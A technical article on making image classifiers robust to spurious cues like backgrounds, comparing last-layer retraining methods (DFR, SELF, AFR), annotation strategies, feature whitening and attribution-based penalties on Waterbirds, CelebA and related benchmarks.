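The comparison is still not quite even, because DFR fits its last layer to validation images that group DRO uses only for choosing settings. On Waterbirds those images are unusually helpful, because their backgrounds are already balanced within each class. LaBonte and colleagues count 133 waterbirds on land among them, more than twice as many as in the training set.

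Kirichenko and colleagues also ran DFR with a reweighting set drawn from the training images, which gives it the same data as group DRO:

| Images used to refit the last layer | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Validation images | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Training images the encoder had already seen | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| Training images, with the minority groups withheld from the encoder | 89.9% | 89.0% |

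On equal data, then, DFR is about a point behind group DRO on Waterbirds and level with it on CelebA, provided the encoder was not trained on the minority images used for the refit. On CelebA, both of the lower rows use the same 1,387 blond men, but DFR scores eight points higher when they are withheld from the encoder's training. An encoder can give photographs it was trained on features that fit their labels unusually well. A last layer fitted to those features can then do worse on new photographs of the same kind, because their features differ. Someone with only a few minority images may do better to save them for the last layer.

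### How many images it takes

The smallest validation groups hold 133 images on Waterbirds and 182 on CelebA, so each fit on four balanced groups uses 532 and 728 images, respectively. The claim that a few hundred labels are enough rests on these counts, but they understate the annotation required.

The ten random draws reuse the smallest group and take new samples from the others. On average, they would use about 1,170 of the 1,199 validation images on Waterbirds and about 4,900 different images on CelebA. An annotator also has to find the rare images before the groups can be balanced. Blond men make up 182 of the 19,867 CelebA validation images, so an annotator going through them in random order would look at about 109 portraits for each blond man. With existing hair-colour labels, the annotator could sort only the 3,056 blond portraits by gender and add a few hundred non-blond portraits,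 or roughly 3,400 portraits for a single balanced set.

*Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) replaces DFR's balanced set with an unequal one of the same total size, using computed group proportions, and finds that this maintains worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. The groups can therefore be unequal in size when minority images are expensive to obtain.

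### Which parts of the recipe matter

With 2,048 features and about 500 images, a linear classifier can fit almost any labeling of the images, including by using features that match the labels by chance. The L1 penalty reduces the number of such features it uses. When Kirichenko and colleagues left out the penalty, their results fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA.

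Averaging the weights of the ten classifiers gives the same scores as averaging their outputs, because the score is a weighted sum. Averaging also helps because each draw contains a different sample of the large groups, and the chance peculiarities of those samples partly cancel. Those of the smallest group do not cancel, because every draw includes all of its images. On CelebA, a single fit reached 85%, and the average of three reached 88.6%.

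The evidence on cutting the large groups down is less clear. The alternative is to keep every image and draw from the groups with equal probability during training. In CelebA's validation set, each image of a blond man would then be drawn about 47 times as often as each image of a woman who is not blond, which makes it easier to memorise. Kirichenko and colleagues got only 67.7% on CelebA this way, 20 points below DFR. They concluded that cutting the groups down is important.

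However, LaBonte and colleagues also sampled the groups equally and reached 87.0% on CelebA and 92.4% on Waterbirds. They used a fixed penalty on the squared weights (an L2 penalty), without an L1 penalty or averaging over ten draws. The low figure of 67.7% therefore probably comes from other details of the training run that produced it. Using held-out images and balancing the groups' influence seem to matter more than the exact balancing method.

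### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

Kirichenko and colleagues also tried the method on cues that networks pick up from ordinary photographs. ImageNet-9 has about 45,000 training images from ImageNet, sorted into nine broad classes. A companion set, Mixed-Rand, shows the same objects pasted onto random backgrounds. This setup needs no group labels, but making the pasted images requires an outline of each object.

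With a last layer fitted to the original photographs, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 92% on objects against plain black and 86% on objects against random backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues then refitted the last layer on Mixed-Rand images, alone or together with an equal number of originals, and measured how far the background still affected the answers:

| Last layer fitted to | Answers unchanged when the background changes | Answers that name the background's class instead of the object's |
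|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 87.5% | 14.8% |
| Mixed-Rand | 92.4% | 11.2% |
| Mixed-Rand and originals | 93.1% | 11.7% |

The first column averages over seven kinds of replacement background, including paintings and plain colours, and the second uses Mixed-Rand test images. The refit removed only about a quarter of the answers that followed the background. Accuracy on the original photographs dropped slightly, as expected when the background helps identify the object.

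The other experiment concerned texture. When an image has the outline of one object and the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, people usually identify it by the outline, while networks trained on ImageNet usually identify it by the surface. Shape bias is the share of such images that a model classifies by shape. Stylized ImageNet is a version of ImageNet in which software has repainted each picture so that its texture no longer indicates the class. Its 1.2 million images keep their ImageNet labels, so they need no new annotation.

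| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network trained on ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| Same network, last layer refitted on stylised images | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Same network, last layer refitted on both | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| Whole network trained on stylised images | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| Whole network trained on both | 34.7% | 74.6% |

Refitting the last layer on stylised images alone raised shape bias by 12.6 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 10.9 points, while training the whole network on them raised shape bias by 60 points. Even with 1.2 million examples, a new last layer could extract little more shape information from an encoder trained on ordinary photographs. On Waterbirds, by contrast, a few hundred images were enough to recover nearly everything. When training used both stylised and ordinary images, the refit came within about four points of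 full training in shape bias and matched its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, after only minutes of computation. The encoder limits the refit mainly when the goal is for the model to give up texture almost entirely.

### Weighting the rare images instead of discarding the rest

Each balanced draw on CelebA leaves out 96% of the labelled validation images. An alternative is to keep them all and multiply the loss on each rare image by a weight $\rho$. This weight is usually the ratio of the group sizes, so a group with a quarter as many images gets a weight of 4. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) show in *Thumb on the Scale* that this ratio is too small when the last layer has many features relative to the number of images.

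They analysed two classes of unequal size whose feature vectors form round, equally wide clouds, with a last layer fitted by squared error. Let $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ be the shares of the rare and the common class, $d$ the number of features, $n$ the number of images and $\delta=d/n$. The weight that gives both classes the same error is

$$\tilde\rho=\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}$$

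If the rare class makes up 20% of the images and there is one feature for every five images, the weight is $4+3\times\frac{0.2}{0.4-0.2}=7$. Written with the numbers of images $n_+$ and $n_-$, the formula simplifies to

$$\tilde\rho=\frac{n_--d/2}{n_+-d/2}$$

Fitting $d$ features has the same effect as losing $d/2$ images from each class, which hurts the smaller class more. When $d/2$ reaches $n_+$, the smaller class has a higher error rate however heavily one weights it.

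Discarding images also equalises the errors, but at a higher rate, because it leaves fewer images per feature. If the centres of the two clouds in the example above are four standard deviations apart, the formulas of Stromberg and colleagues give an error of 5.5% with the weight of 7 and 9.1% after discarding images from the common class. An ideal classifier would have an error of 2.3%. DFR should lose less accuracy than this comparison suggests because its ten draws bring back some of the discarded images, though the analysis does not cover this variant.

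In practice, it is hard to decide what $d$ should count. If $d$ counts every feature, it is 2,048 for a ResNet-50, and half of that is far more than CelebA's 182 blond men, so no weight would work. But most features largely repeat one another. Stromberg and colleagues counted the independent directions needed to capture 99% of the variation and found only three for a ResNet-34 that classified CelebA portraits by whether the hair is straight. With $d=3$, the correction matters only for tiny sets. For 20 images, 21% of them in the rare class, it raises the weight from 3.8 to about 5.3, and the larger weight did clearly better in the experiment. For 1,000 images, the weight stays at 3.8.

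A harder task, telling deer from horses, had nine such directions. With 20 images, 17% of them in the rare class, the formula predicts that no weight can equalise the errors, and in the experiment they were still unequal at a weight of 60. All these tests concern a rare class, though, rather than a minority group defined by a cue. They are better evidence for the theory's general prediction than for its exact weights in DFR's setting.

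### Whitening the features

Holstege and colleagues use whitening to stop an L2 penalty from favouring a high-variance cue, and whitening can also be added to DFR. DFR already rescales each feature to the same variance, but this does not replace whitening, because many features can carry the same signal.

Suppose 100 rescaled features respond identically to water. The last layer can give water a total effect of $a$ on the score by putting a weight of $a/100$ on each feature, for a penalty of $100\times(a/100)^2=a^2/100$. A bird feature with no duplicates would incur a penalty of $a^2$ for the same effect. Whitening merges the 100 copies into one direction, so the penalty for water also becomes $a^2$.

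Holstege and colleagues fitted a last layer on Waterbirds without group labels. Whitening the features gave a worst-group accuracy 13.5 points higher than no rescaling and 23.6 points higher than rescaling each feature separately, so separate rescaling lowered accuracy by about 10 points. When combined with DFR, whitening also raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on CelebA.

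That experiment is limited evidence about the original DFR for two reasons. First, the Waterbirds validation set had only 13 waterbirds on land instead of the usual 133, so each balanced fit used 52 images, and the penalty matters more with so few. Second, Holstege and colleagues used an L2 penalty, while the original DFR uses L1. In the example with 100 copies, the L1 penalty would be $100\times a/100=a$, the same as for a single feature. The original DFR may therefore gain less from whitening.

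With so few images, whitening also risks amplifying noise, because it scales up the directions in which the features hardly vary, and some of these contain only noise. Holstege and colleagues reduced this risk by adjusting the estimated variances before whitening. In their simulations without that adjustment, accuracy dropped sharply when the number of noise features was close to the number of images.

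Whitening cannot replace group balancing when the cue is the more reliable predictor. In the simulated data of Holstege and colleagues, the core feature determined the label almost perfectly, while the cue agreed with the label 90% of the time but varied five times as much. Their theorem implies that after whitening, the core feature contributes about 0.97 to the score and the cue about 0.02. But in the earlier example, where the core feature was right 90% of the time and the cue 95%, the cue received the larger weight because of its accuracy, not its scale. Whitening would not reduce that weight, and only images that break the correlation could.

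## Choosing which images people should label

Much of the annotation effort in DFR goes into finding the minority images. About one in 17 blond people in CelebA's validation data is a man. An annotator who goes through only the blond portraits, in random order, would therefore check about 130 to find eight men and about 1,540 to find 92.

### How many minority images are enough

LaBonte and colleagues measured how accuracy depends on the number of minority images. They started with 368 CelebA portraits, 92 from each group, and replaced some of the blond men with blond women, which kept the total and the class balance the same. The middle column below shows how much searching to expect at the rate just given.

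| Blond men in the set | Blond portraits to check | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 35 | 61.1% |
| 5 | about 85 | 62.8% |
| 12 | about 200 | 72.0% |
| 23 | about 385 | 78.2% |
| 46 | about 770 | 83.7% |
| 92 | about 1,540 | 88.7% |

Standard training scored 44.1%. Using 23 photographs of blond men produced 34 of the 45 points gained over that score, while going from 46 photographs to 92 added five points and required about 770 more checks. The 17-point gain in the first row is the most surprising, since two photographs can hardly teach a network what blond men look like. Most of that gain must come from the balance between the classes, because half of the images in the refitting set show blond people, compared with 15% of the training images.

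LaBonte and colleagues report that the first quarter of the worst-group data gives 67% of the gain, averaged over two image datasets and two text datasets. Their figures for the four datasets average only 56%, and vary too much for any average to be a good guide. The first quarter gave 77% of the gain on CelebA and 95% on CivilComments, a set of online comments sorted into toxic and harmless. It gave 44% on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, but the total gain there was less than one point.

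On Waterbirds it was 7%. The refitting set was so small that the lowest settings left no minority images in it, and worst-group accuracy fell to 53.5%, compared with 72.4% for standard training. Without minority images, the background always matches the bird, so refitting can only strengthen the model's reliance on the background.

### Balancing only the classes

Class balance explains part of the gain, so one could skip the search and balance only the classes. LaBonte and colleagues refitted the last layer on half of the validation set, sampling the two classes equally often and ignoring the groups.

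| Last layer refitted with | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% |
| Balanced classes | 92.6% | 73.7% |
| Balanced groups | 92.4% | 87.0% |

The backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set are already balanced within each class, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. Even refitting without any balancing helps, because the background barely predicts the class in that set. The Waterbirds result therefore doesn't show that group labels are unnecessary.

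CelebA's validation set has the same skew as its training set. When the classes have equal weight, blond men make up 6% of the blond half, or 3% of the total, compared with 25% under DFR. The 13-point gap between the last two rows is a better estimate of how much group labels help when nobody has balanced the data in advance.

### Asking about images on which two models disagree

Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), also by LaBonte and colleagues, has software choose the images that a person labels. Its most successful version works as follows:

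1. Train the network in the standard way and save a copy partway through, after 10%, 20% or 50% of the training.
2. Run both the finished network and the early copy on held-out images that need no labels.
3. For each image, compare the two sets of class probabilities by their KL divergence, which is zero when they match and grows as they move apart.
4. Send the 20, 100 or 500 images with the largest divergence to a person, who gives the class of each one.
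5. Finetune the last layer on these images, starting from its existing weights and drawing the classes equally often.

The annotator only has to say "waterbird" or "landbird" and does not need to know that the background is a problem.

A simplified model shows why disagreement should point to minority images. Let $c$ be the strength of the core feature and $s$ that of the cue, each positive when it points to "waterbird". Suppose that the finished network scores an image as $\alpha c+\beta s$ and the early copy as $\alpha' c+\beta' s$, with the same total weight, so $\alpha+\beta=\alpha'+\beta'$. The scores then differ by

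$$(\alpha-\alpha')(c-s)$$

For a gull on water with $c=3$ and $s=2$, the second factor is 1. For the same gull on land, $s=-2$ and the factor is 5, so the disagreement is five times as large, whichever network relies more on the background. This reasoning depends on both networks having the same features and differing only in how they weigh them, which is at best roughly true of a network that is still training.

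SELF reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.0% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA. The CelebA accuracy is ten points higher than with class-balanced refitting, but the choice of images explains little of that gain. Only 2% of the selected portraits showed blond men, compared with 1% of those available. When LaBonte and colleagues chose the images at random and finetuned in the same way, they got 80.2%, although accuracy varied much more across the three runs.

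Two other differences between SELF and class-balanced refitting probably matter more. SELF adjusts the existing last layer instead of fitting a new one, which limits the harm from using a small set. It also searches many combinations of settings for the one with the best worst-group accuracy, while class-balanced refitting used fixed settings.

On CelebA, selecting the images the network got most wrong yielded far more blond men (25% of the selection), but worst-group accuracy was no better, at 83.0%. After finetuning, the last layer classified only a quarter of these images correctly. Many were probably mislabelled or too hard to classify with the existing features. So a large share of minority images is not enough if the selection also includes many mislabelled images.

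Accuracy on the image datasets generally rose with the number of images selected, so the minimum of 20 label requests may not be enough to reach the best scores.

### Giving more weight to poorly predicted images

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) makes no requests at all. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train the network on 80% of the training set and refit the last layer on the other 20%, where every image already has a class label. Image $i$ gets the weight

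$$\mu_i=\frac{e^{-\gamma\hat p_i}/N_{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma\hat p_j}/N_{y_j}}$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the original network's probability for the correct class, $N_{y_i}$ is the number of refitting images in that class, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly mistakes count. With $\gamma=0$ the formula only balances the classes. The refit minimises the weighted loss plus a penalty on the squared distance from the original last layer, which stops the new layer from losing accuracy on the majority groups.

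Suppose $\gamma=4.4$ and the network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.95 for a gull on water and 0.30 for a gull on land. Both are waterbirds, so the class term is the same and the weights are proportional to $e^{-4.18}=0.015$ and $e^{-1.32}=0.267$. The gull on land therefore gets about 17 times the weight. In the training set, waterbirds on water outnumber those on land by 19 to 1, so a factor of this size would roughly cancel the imbalance.

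On the real Waterbirds data, Qiu and colleagues found that at this $\gamma$ each of the two waterbird groups had 31% of the total weight, while landbirds on land had 23% and landbirds on water had 15%. Worst-group accuracy was 90.4%, and it stayed well above that of standard training for every $\gamma$ they tried between 0 and 30.

On CelebA, AFR reached only 82.0%. The network does badly on many blond women as well as on blond men, and because the women outnumber the men by about 16 to 1, they get most of the added weight. A small $\gamma$ gives blond men too little weight, while a large one gives the blond class as a whole so much that accuracy on people who are not blond falls. The same refit reached 86% with weights computed from the true groups.

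A better weighting formula would probably not help. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find the weighting that best balanced the groups, using only the original predictions and the class labels, and it also failed on CelebA. Any rule limited to these inputs gives the same weight to a man and to a woman whose hair colour is hard for the model to classify, if their labels and predictions match. Some methods that train without group labels avoid this limit because they don't rely on reweighting. Correct-n-Contrast, which trains a second network to give similar features to images of the same class that the first network classified differently, scored 88.8% on CelebA, but it takes several times as long as standard training.

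### Why refitting on imbalanced images can help

LaBonte and colleagues reported a gain that did not seem to require better group balance. They set aside a random 5% of the training data, trained the network on the rest, and refitted the last layer on the part set aside, balancing the classes in both stages. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.3% to 74.1% on CelebA and from 60.2% to 80.7% on CivilComments, even though both parts had the same mix of groups and so the same share of exceptions. They called this a "free lunch" and did not determine the cause.

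Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that neural collapse explained why last-layer retraining works. Neural collapse is the tendency of long training to pull all images of a class towards one point in feature space. The majority groups would determine where that point lies, and the last layer would inherit their bias. Held-out images would not have collapsed, so refitting the last layer to them might produce the boundary with the widest margin, the one farthest from the nearest examples. In some settings that boundary is also the best one for the worst group.

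They measured collapse by comparing the spread of features within classes, $\Sigma_A$, with the spread between the class averages, $\Sigma_R$:

$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_A\Sigma_R^{\dagger}\big)$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $\Sigma_R^{\dagger}$ a generalised inverse. Full collapse would bring this to zero. It came nowhere near zero, even after more than three times the usual training, and it was of similar size on training and held-out images. The second half of the explanation did no better. The refitted layer was still far from the widest-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps, and the size of a group's margin was only weakly related to its accuracy.

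Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of minority to majority images from 1:20 to 1:1, separately for the original training and the refitting, with the amount of data fixed and the classes balanced. Refitting gave a clear gain only when its images were better balanced by group than those used for the original training, and it hurt performance when they were worse balanced. This agrees with the simple account of DFR, in which each feature's weight depends on how often it predicts the correct label in the refitting set, so the weights shouldn't change if the mix of groups stays the same.

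The "free lunch" then comes from a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes during the original training by drawing examples of the rarer class more often. Hill and colleagues found that this can badly damage worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments when the whole network is trained that way. Refitting a single layer avoids this problem, so it recovers roughly the accuracy that a better-chosen form of class balancing would have achieved from the start. Without class balancing, refitting on examples with the original mix brought no improvement on any of the four datasets.

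A few combinations on CelebA and CivilComments beat every version of standard training by at least one standard deviation over three runs. The particular images chosen may therefore have some effect, but probably not a large one.

### Labelling the images the model is least sure of

If group balance matters most, a selection method should be judged by how many minority images it finds per label. Active learning, in which a model repeatedly picks the next images for people to label, can find them well under the right conditions. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) used the simplest rule, picking the images whose most likely class has the lowest probability. On Waterbirds, this heavily favoured birds on the wrong background. It matched the final accuracy of random selection with a fifth of the labels, and with the same number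 of labels it was about 25 percentage points more accurate on the minority groups.

The advantage was smaller on unedited photographs. Tamkin and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect people in scenes where those with people usually had buildings and those without people usually had trees. On this task, the rule needed 1.6 times fewer labels than random selection and ended two points ahead. It gave no benefit, or did harm, when the network started from random weights. This is probably because pretrained features separate birds from backgrounds much more cleanly, so a pretrained network is uncertain when the two conflict.

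In *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Chew and Wang (2026) compared three selection rules with random choice. Between 30% and 54% of the images the rules picked came from minority groups, compared with 3.6% of those picked at random.

Finding the images was not enough to correct the model. Chew and Wang began with 4,500 labelled images and added 500 more over five rounds. They used their version of Waterbirds, with classes of equal size and 5% minority images. The model trained with images chosen by one of the three rules reached 39.1% accuracy on the minority group, compared with 43.8% when the images were chosen at random. The network could memorise the few hundred added images, and the original images outweighed them in the average loss.

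Their remedy, cumulative active meta-learning (CAML), keeps each new batch $D_i$ apart from the initial set $D_0$. After $n$ rounds the network minimises

$$L_n(\theta)=\ell_{D_0}(\theta)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_{D_i}\big(\theta-\eta\nabla L_{i-1}(\theta)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\ell_D$ is the loss on set $D$ and $\eta$ a step size. Each term in the sum takes a trial training step on the earlier objective and then measures the loss on the new batch. A solution scores well only if learning from the old images also helps with the new ones. With the rule that had scored 39.1%, CAML reached 69.0%.

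Some of that gain may be due to weight alone, because the formula gives each batch of 100 images as much weight as the 4,500 original ones. Weight can't explain all of it, because CAML also gained 14 points with randomly chosen images, and giving those extra weight doesn't change the mix of groups. Chew and Wang retrained the entire network each time. Refitting only the last layer on the selected images would take less computation, and Kirichenko and colleagues' results on CelebA suggest that minority images can help more in refitting that layer than in training the encoder.

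### Choosing a checkpoint after the repair

Group labels can also help choose which encoder to repair. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, train a network briefly, average the feature vectors of each class into a prototype, and give each training image a margin:

$$s=\cos(z,\mu_{\text{own}})-\cos(z,\mu_{\text{other}})$$

where $z$ is the image's feature vector and the two $\mu$ are the prototypes of its own class and the other class. A gull in a forest resembles the average landbird more than most gulls do, so its margin is low. They split the training set at the median margin. Training then continues with a penalty for unequal losses in the two halves, and for scores that a simple rescaling would improve in either half.

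On Waterbirds, the split put roughly 95% of the minority images in the low half, judging by the accuracy Wang and colleagues report for it. Minority images still make up no more than a tenth of that half, because there are only 240 of them and each half contains about 2,400 images.

ProME then saves several checkpoints during training, fits a group-balanced last layer to each, and keeps the checkpoint and layer with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. It reached 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, at most one point above the original DFR, which is not a clear improvement on either dataset.

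The internal comparisons by Wang and colleagues are more informative. On Waterbirds, four variants of the training stage scored between 69.0% and 81.2% before the last layer was refitted, and between 90.3% and 91.6% afterwards. Removing the penalty made no visible difference to the final score. On CelebA, however, repairing a single checkpoint gave 86.9%, while repairing several and keeping the best gave 89.3%. The elaborate training seems to add little, but anyone who plans to refit the last layer should compare checkpoints after the refit, because their ranking beforehand does little to predict their final ranking.

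### Group labels used to choose the settings

Several of these methods advertise that they train without group labels and then use many of them to choose settings.

| Method | Labels used to fit the last layer | Group labels used to choose settings | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced refitting | Class labels, half of the validation set | None | 92.6% | 73.7% |
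| SELF | Class labels, 20 to 500 images | Other half of the validation set | 93.0% | 83.9% |
| AFR | Class labels, 20% of the training set | Validation set | 90.4% | 82.0% |
| DFR | Group labels, validation set | Same images | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ProME | Group labels, validation set | Same images | 93.1% | 89.3% |

On CelebA, SELF requires people to provide at most 500 class labels, but it can also use more than 9,900 group-labelled portraits to choose its settings. If those group labels are counted, SELF saves no annotation compared with DFR.

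Both SELF and AFR can work with far fewer group labels. LaBonte and colleagues cut SELF's group labels to 1%, which left six images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA, and found that it kept most of its accuracy. Qiu and colleagues got nearly the full improvement from AFR on Waterbirds with five group-labelled images. Samples this small can't measure worst-group accuracy reliably. For example, a random draw of 99 CelebA portraits contains no blond man about 40% of the time. It seems more likely that most of the available settings work reasonably well, so a poor choice does little harm. This is not true of every method, since Just Train Twice's worst-group accuracy on CelebA halved without group labels to guide its settings.

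The same experiments suggest that a handful of group labels is better used to check a method that doesn't train on them, while a few hundred are worth using to fit the last layer directly. When Qiu and colleagues gave DFR the five Waterbirds images to fit its last layer, it overfitted and did worse than standard training. On CelebA, DFR did better than AFR once enough group labels were available.

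## Penalising explanations that fall outside human-marked regions

Refitting the last layer on balanced groups requires at least a few images that break the usual pattern, so it won't work if every waterbird in a collection has water behind it. A person can still mark the background in each photograph. A training method can then compute an attribution map (a heatmap of what influenced the output) and add a penalty to the loss for any contribution from the marked region.

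### Input gradients and Grad-CAM

The simplest attribution map is the input gradient. For each pixel value $x_d$, it gives $\partial s/\partial x_d$, the rate at which a class score $s$ changes when that value changes slightly. If the gradient is large over the lake behind a gull, small changes to the lake pixels would change the score.

The map must be quick to compute, because training recomputes it at every step. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, timed input gradients at 45 microseconds per handwritten-digit image. LIME, which repeatedly hides parts of an image and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs, took 1.5 seconds.

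Raw gradients tend to look like scattered dots. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, get a smoother map from the last convolutional layer. That layer holds a set of feature maps $A^k$, each a coarse grid showing where in the image feature $k$ responded. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over each grid to get a weight for the feature, then adds up the weighted grids:

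$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here $Z$ is the number of grid cells, and the maximum removes cells that count against the class. In a ResNet-50, the last layer takes the average of each feature map as input, so $\alpha_k^c$ is that layer's weight for feature $k$, up to a constant factor. The map shows where the features that raise the "waterbird" score responded. But each cell depends on a wide area of the picture, so a cell over the gull can also contain information about the water around it.

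### The "right for the right reasons" loss

Ross and colleagues put the input gradient into the training loss:

$$L=\sum_{n,k}-y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for image $n$ and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. In the second term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if a person has marked pixel $d$ of image $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. This term grows with the squared gradient inside the marked region, and an image without marks adds nothing to it. The third term is the usual penalty on large network weights $\theta_i$.

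The penalty uses logarithms of the probabilities because a penalty on the gradient of the probabilities themselves would hardly affect images that the network classifies confidently, and a trained network classifies most of its training images that way. With two classes, let $s$ be the score and $p$ the probability of the first class. The gradient of $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of $s$, while the gradient of $\log p+\log(1-p)$ is $(1-2p)$ times the gradient of $s$. At $p=0.99$, these factors are about $0.01$ and $-0.98$.

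Ross and colleagues tested the loss on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A small network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. The same network reached 96% on ordinary digits without squares. With the squares marked as irrelevant, its accuracy on the decoy test images also rose to 96%.

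That experiment marked the square in every training image. Another tested how many marked images it takes to move a network from the rule it normally learns to a second rule, using tiny artificial images that both rules classified equally well. It took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the set, when training drew images at random, and 50 when every training batch included marked images.

The strength $\lambda_1$ is hard to choose. Validation images usually contain the same cue as the training images, so choosing it by validation accuracy favours a model that uses the cue. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are of similar size, which requires no group labels. They found that being off by a factor of ten did little harm.

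They also tried a version without human marks. It trains a network, finds the pixels where that network's gradients are largest, trains another network with a penalty on gradients at those pixels, and repeats. A person then only has to choose among a handful of trained models. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to recover the accuracy on ordinary digits.

### Why the penalty needs no minority images

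Suppose a linear model receives two numbers per image, an object value $o$ and a background value $b$, and predicts $w_o o+w_b b$. In training, both numbers always equal the correct answer, $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird. Any weights that sum to 1 then fit every image perfectly. On a waterbird on land, where $o=1$ and $b=-1$, the prediction is $w_o-w_b$:

| Weights ($w_o$, $w_b$) | Training error | Prediction for a waterbird on land |
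|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0 | −1 (wrong) |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 (undecided) |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 (right) |

The data cannot distinguish between these solutions. Group balancing cannot either, since two of the four groups are empty, and an ordinary penalty on the squared weights leads to the solution in the middle row. The input gradient with respect to the background is $w_b$, so marking the background as irrelevant adds $\lambda w_b^2$ to the loss. Only the solution in the last row has zero error and zero background penalty. The mask provides information that would otherwise have to come from minority images.

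The result is less clean when the object is harder to read than the background. Let $o$ equal the correct answer plus random noise with variance 0.25, while $b$ remains exact. Without a penalty, the best fit puts all the weight on the background. With one, the minimum of the expected squared error plus $\lambda w_b^2$ has

$$\frac{w_b}{w_o}=\frac{0.25}{\lambda}$$

At $\lambda=0.25$ the object and background weights are both 0.44. At $\lambda=2.5$ the object weight is 0.74 and the background weight is 0.07. The penalty now trades off against the fit, and a weak penalty leaves much of the weight on the background cue.

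### Four ways to compare a map with a box

Drawing a box around an object takes much less work than tracing its outline, but the corners of the box contain background. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023), Rao, Böhle and colleagues compared four losses that use boxes. Let $M_i$ be 1 if cell $i$ is inside the box and 0 otherwise, $A_i$ the attribution of cell $i$, and $A_i^+$ its positive part. A hat marks a map divided by its largest value (its largest absolute value for $\hat A_i$), and $N$ is the number of cells.

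| Loss | Formula | Inside the box | Outside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\lvert M_i-\hat A_i^+\rvert$ | Rewards filling every cell | Punishes positive attribution |
| Per-pixel cross-entropy | $-\frac{1}{\sum_i M_i}\sum_i M_i\log\hat A_i^+$ | Rewards filling every cell | No effect |
| RRR* | $\sum_i(1-M_i)\hat A_i^2$ | No effect | Punishes positive and negative attribution |
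| Energy | $-\sum_i M_iA_i^+\big/\sum_iA_i^+$ | Rewards a larger share of the total | Punishes a larger share of the total |

RRR* adapts the penalty by Ross and colleagues to work with any attribution map. The Energy loss is the negative of the Energy score, which is the fraction of positive attribution that lies inside the box.

For a four-cell map with values of 8 and 2 inside the box and 4 and 2 outside, the Energy score is $(8+2)/16=0.625$. The table compares two changes to this map: clearing the outside cells and filling the weak cell inside the box.

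| Map (inside; outside) | L1 | Cross-entropy | RRR* | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2; 4, 2 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Outside cleared: 8, 2; 0, 0 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0 | 1 |
| Box filled: 8, 8; 4, 2 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.73 |

The L1 loss improves equally in both cases. If the weak cell is a corner of the box that contains forest, L1 rewards the model for using the forest. Cross-entropy does too, and it never discourages attribution outside the box. The Energy loss also improves a little as attribution fills the box, but it can reach its best value without a full box, as long as nothing outside contributes.

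This difference matters when the boxes are inaccurate. When Rao and colleagues enlarged the training boxes by up to 50%, models trained with the Energy loss were almost unaffected, while those trained with L1 got steadily worse at keeping attribution on the object.

### Better maps and a smaller gain in accuracy

A small number of boxes can change the maps. On PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs that often show several objects, Rao and colleagues annotated 1% of the training images (25 images). The Energy score rose by up to 23 percentage points, while F1, a measure that combines missed and false labels, fell by 0.3 points. Annotating 10% of the images worked about as well as annotating all of them.

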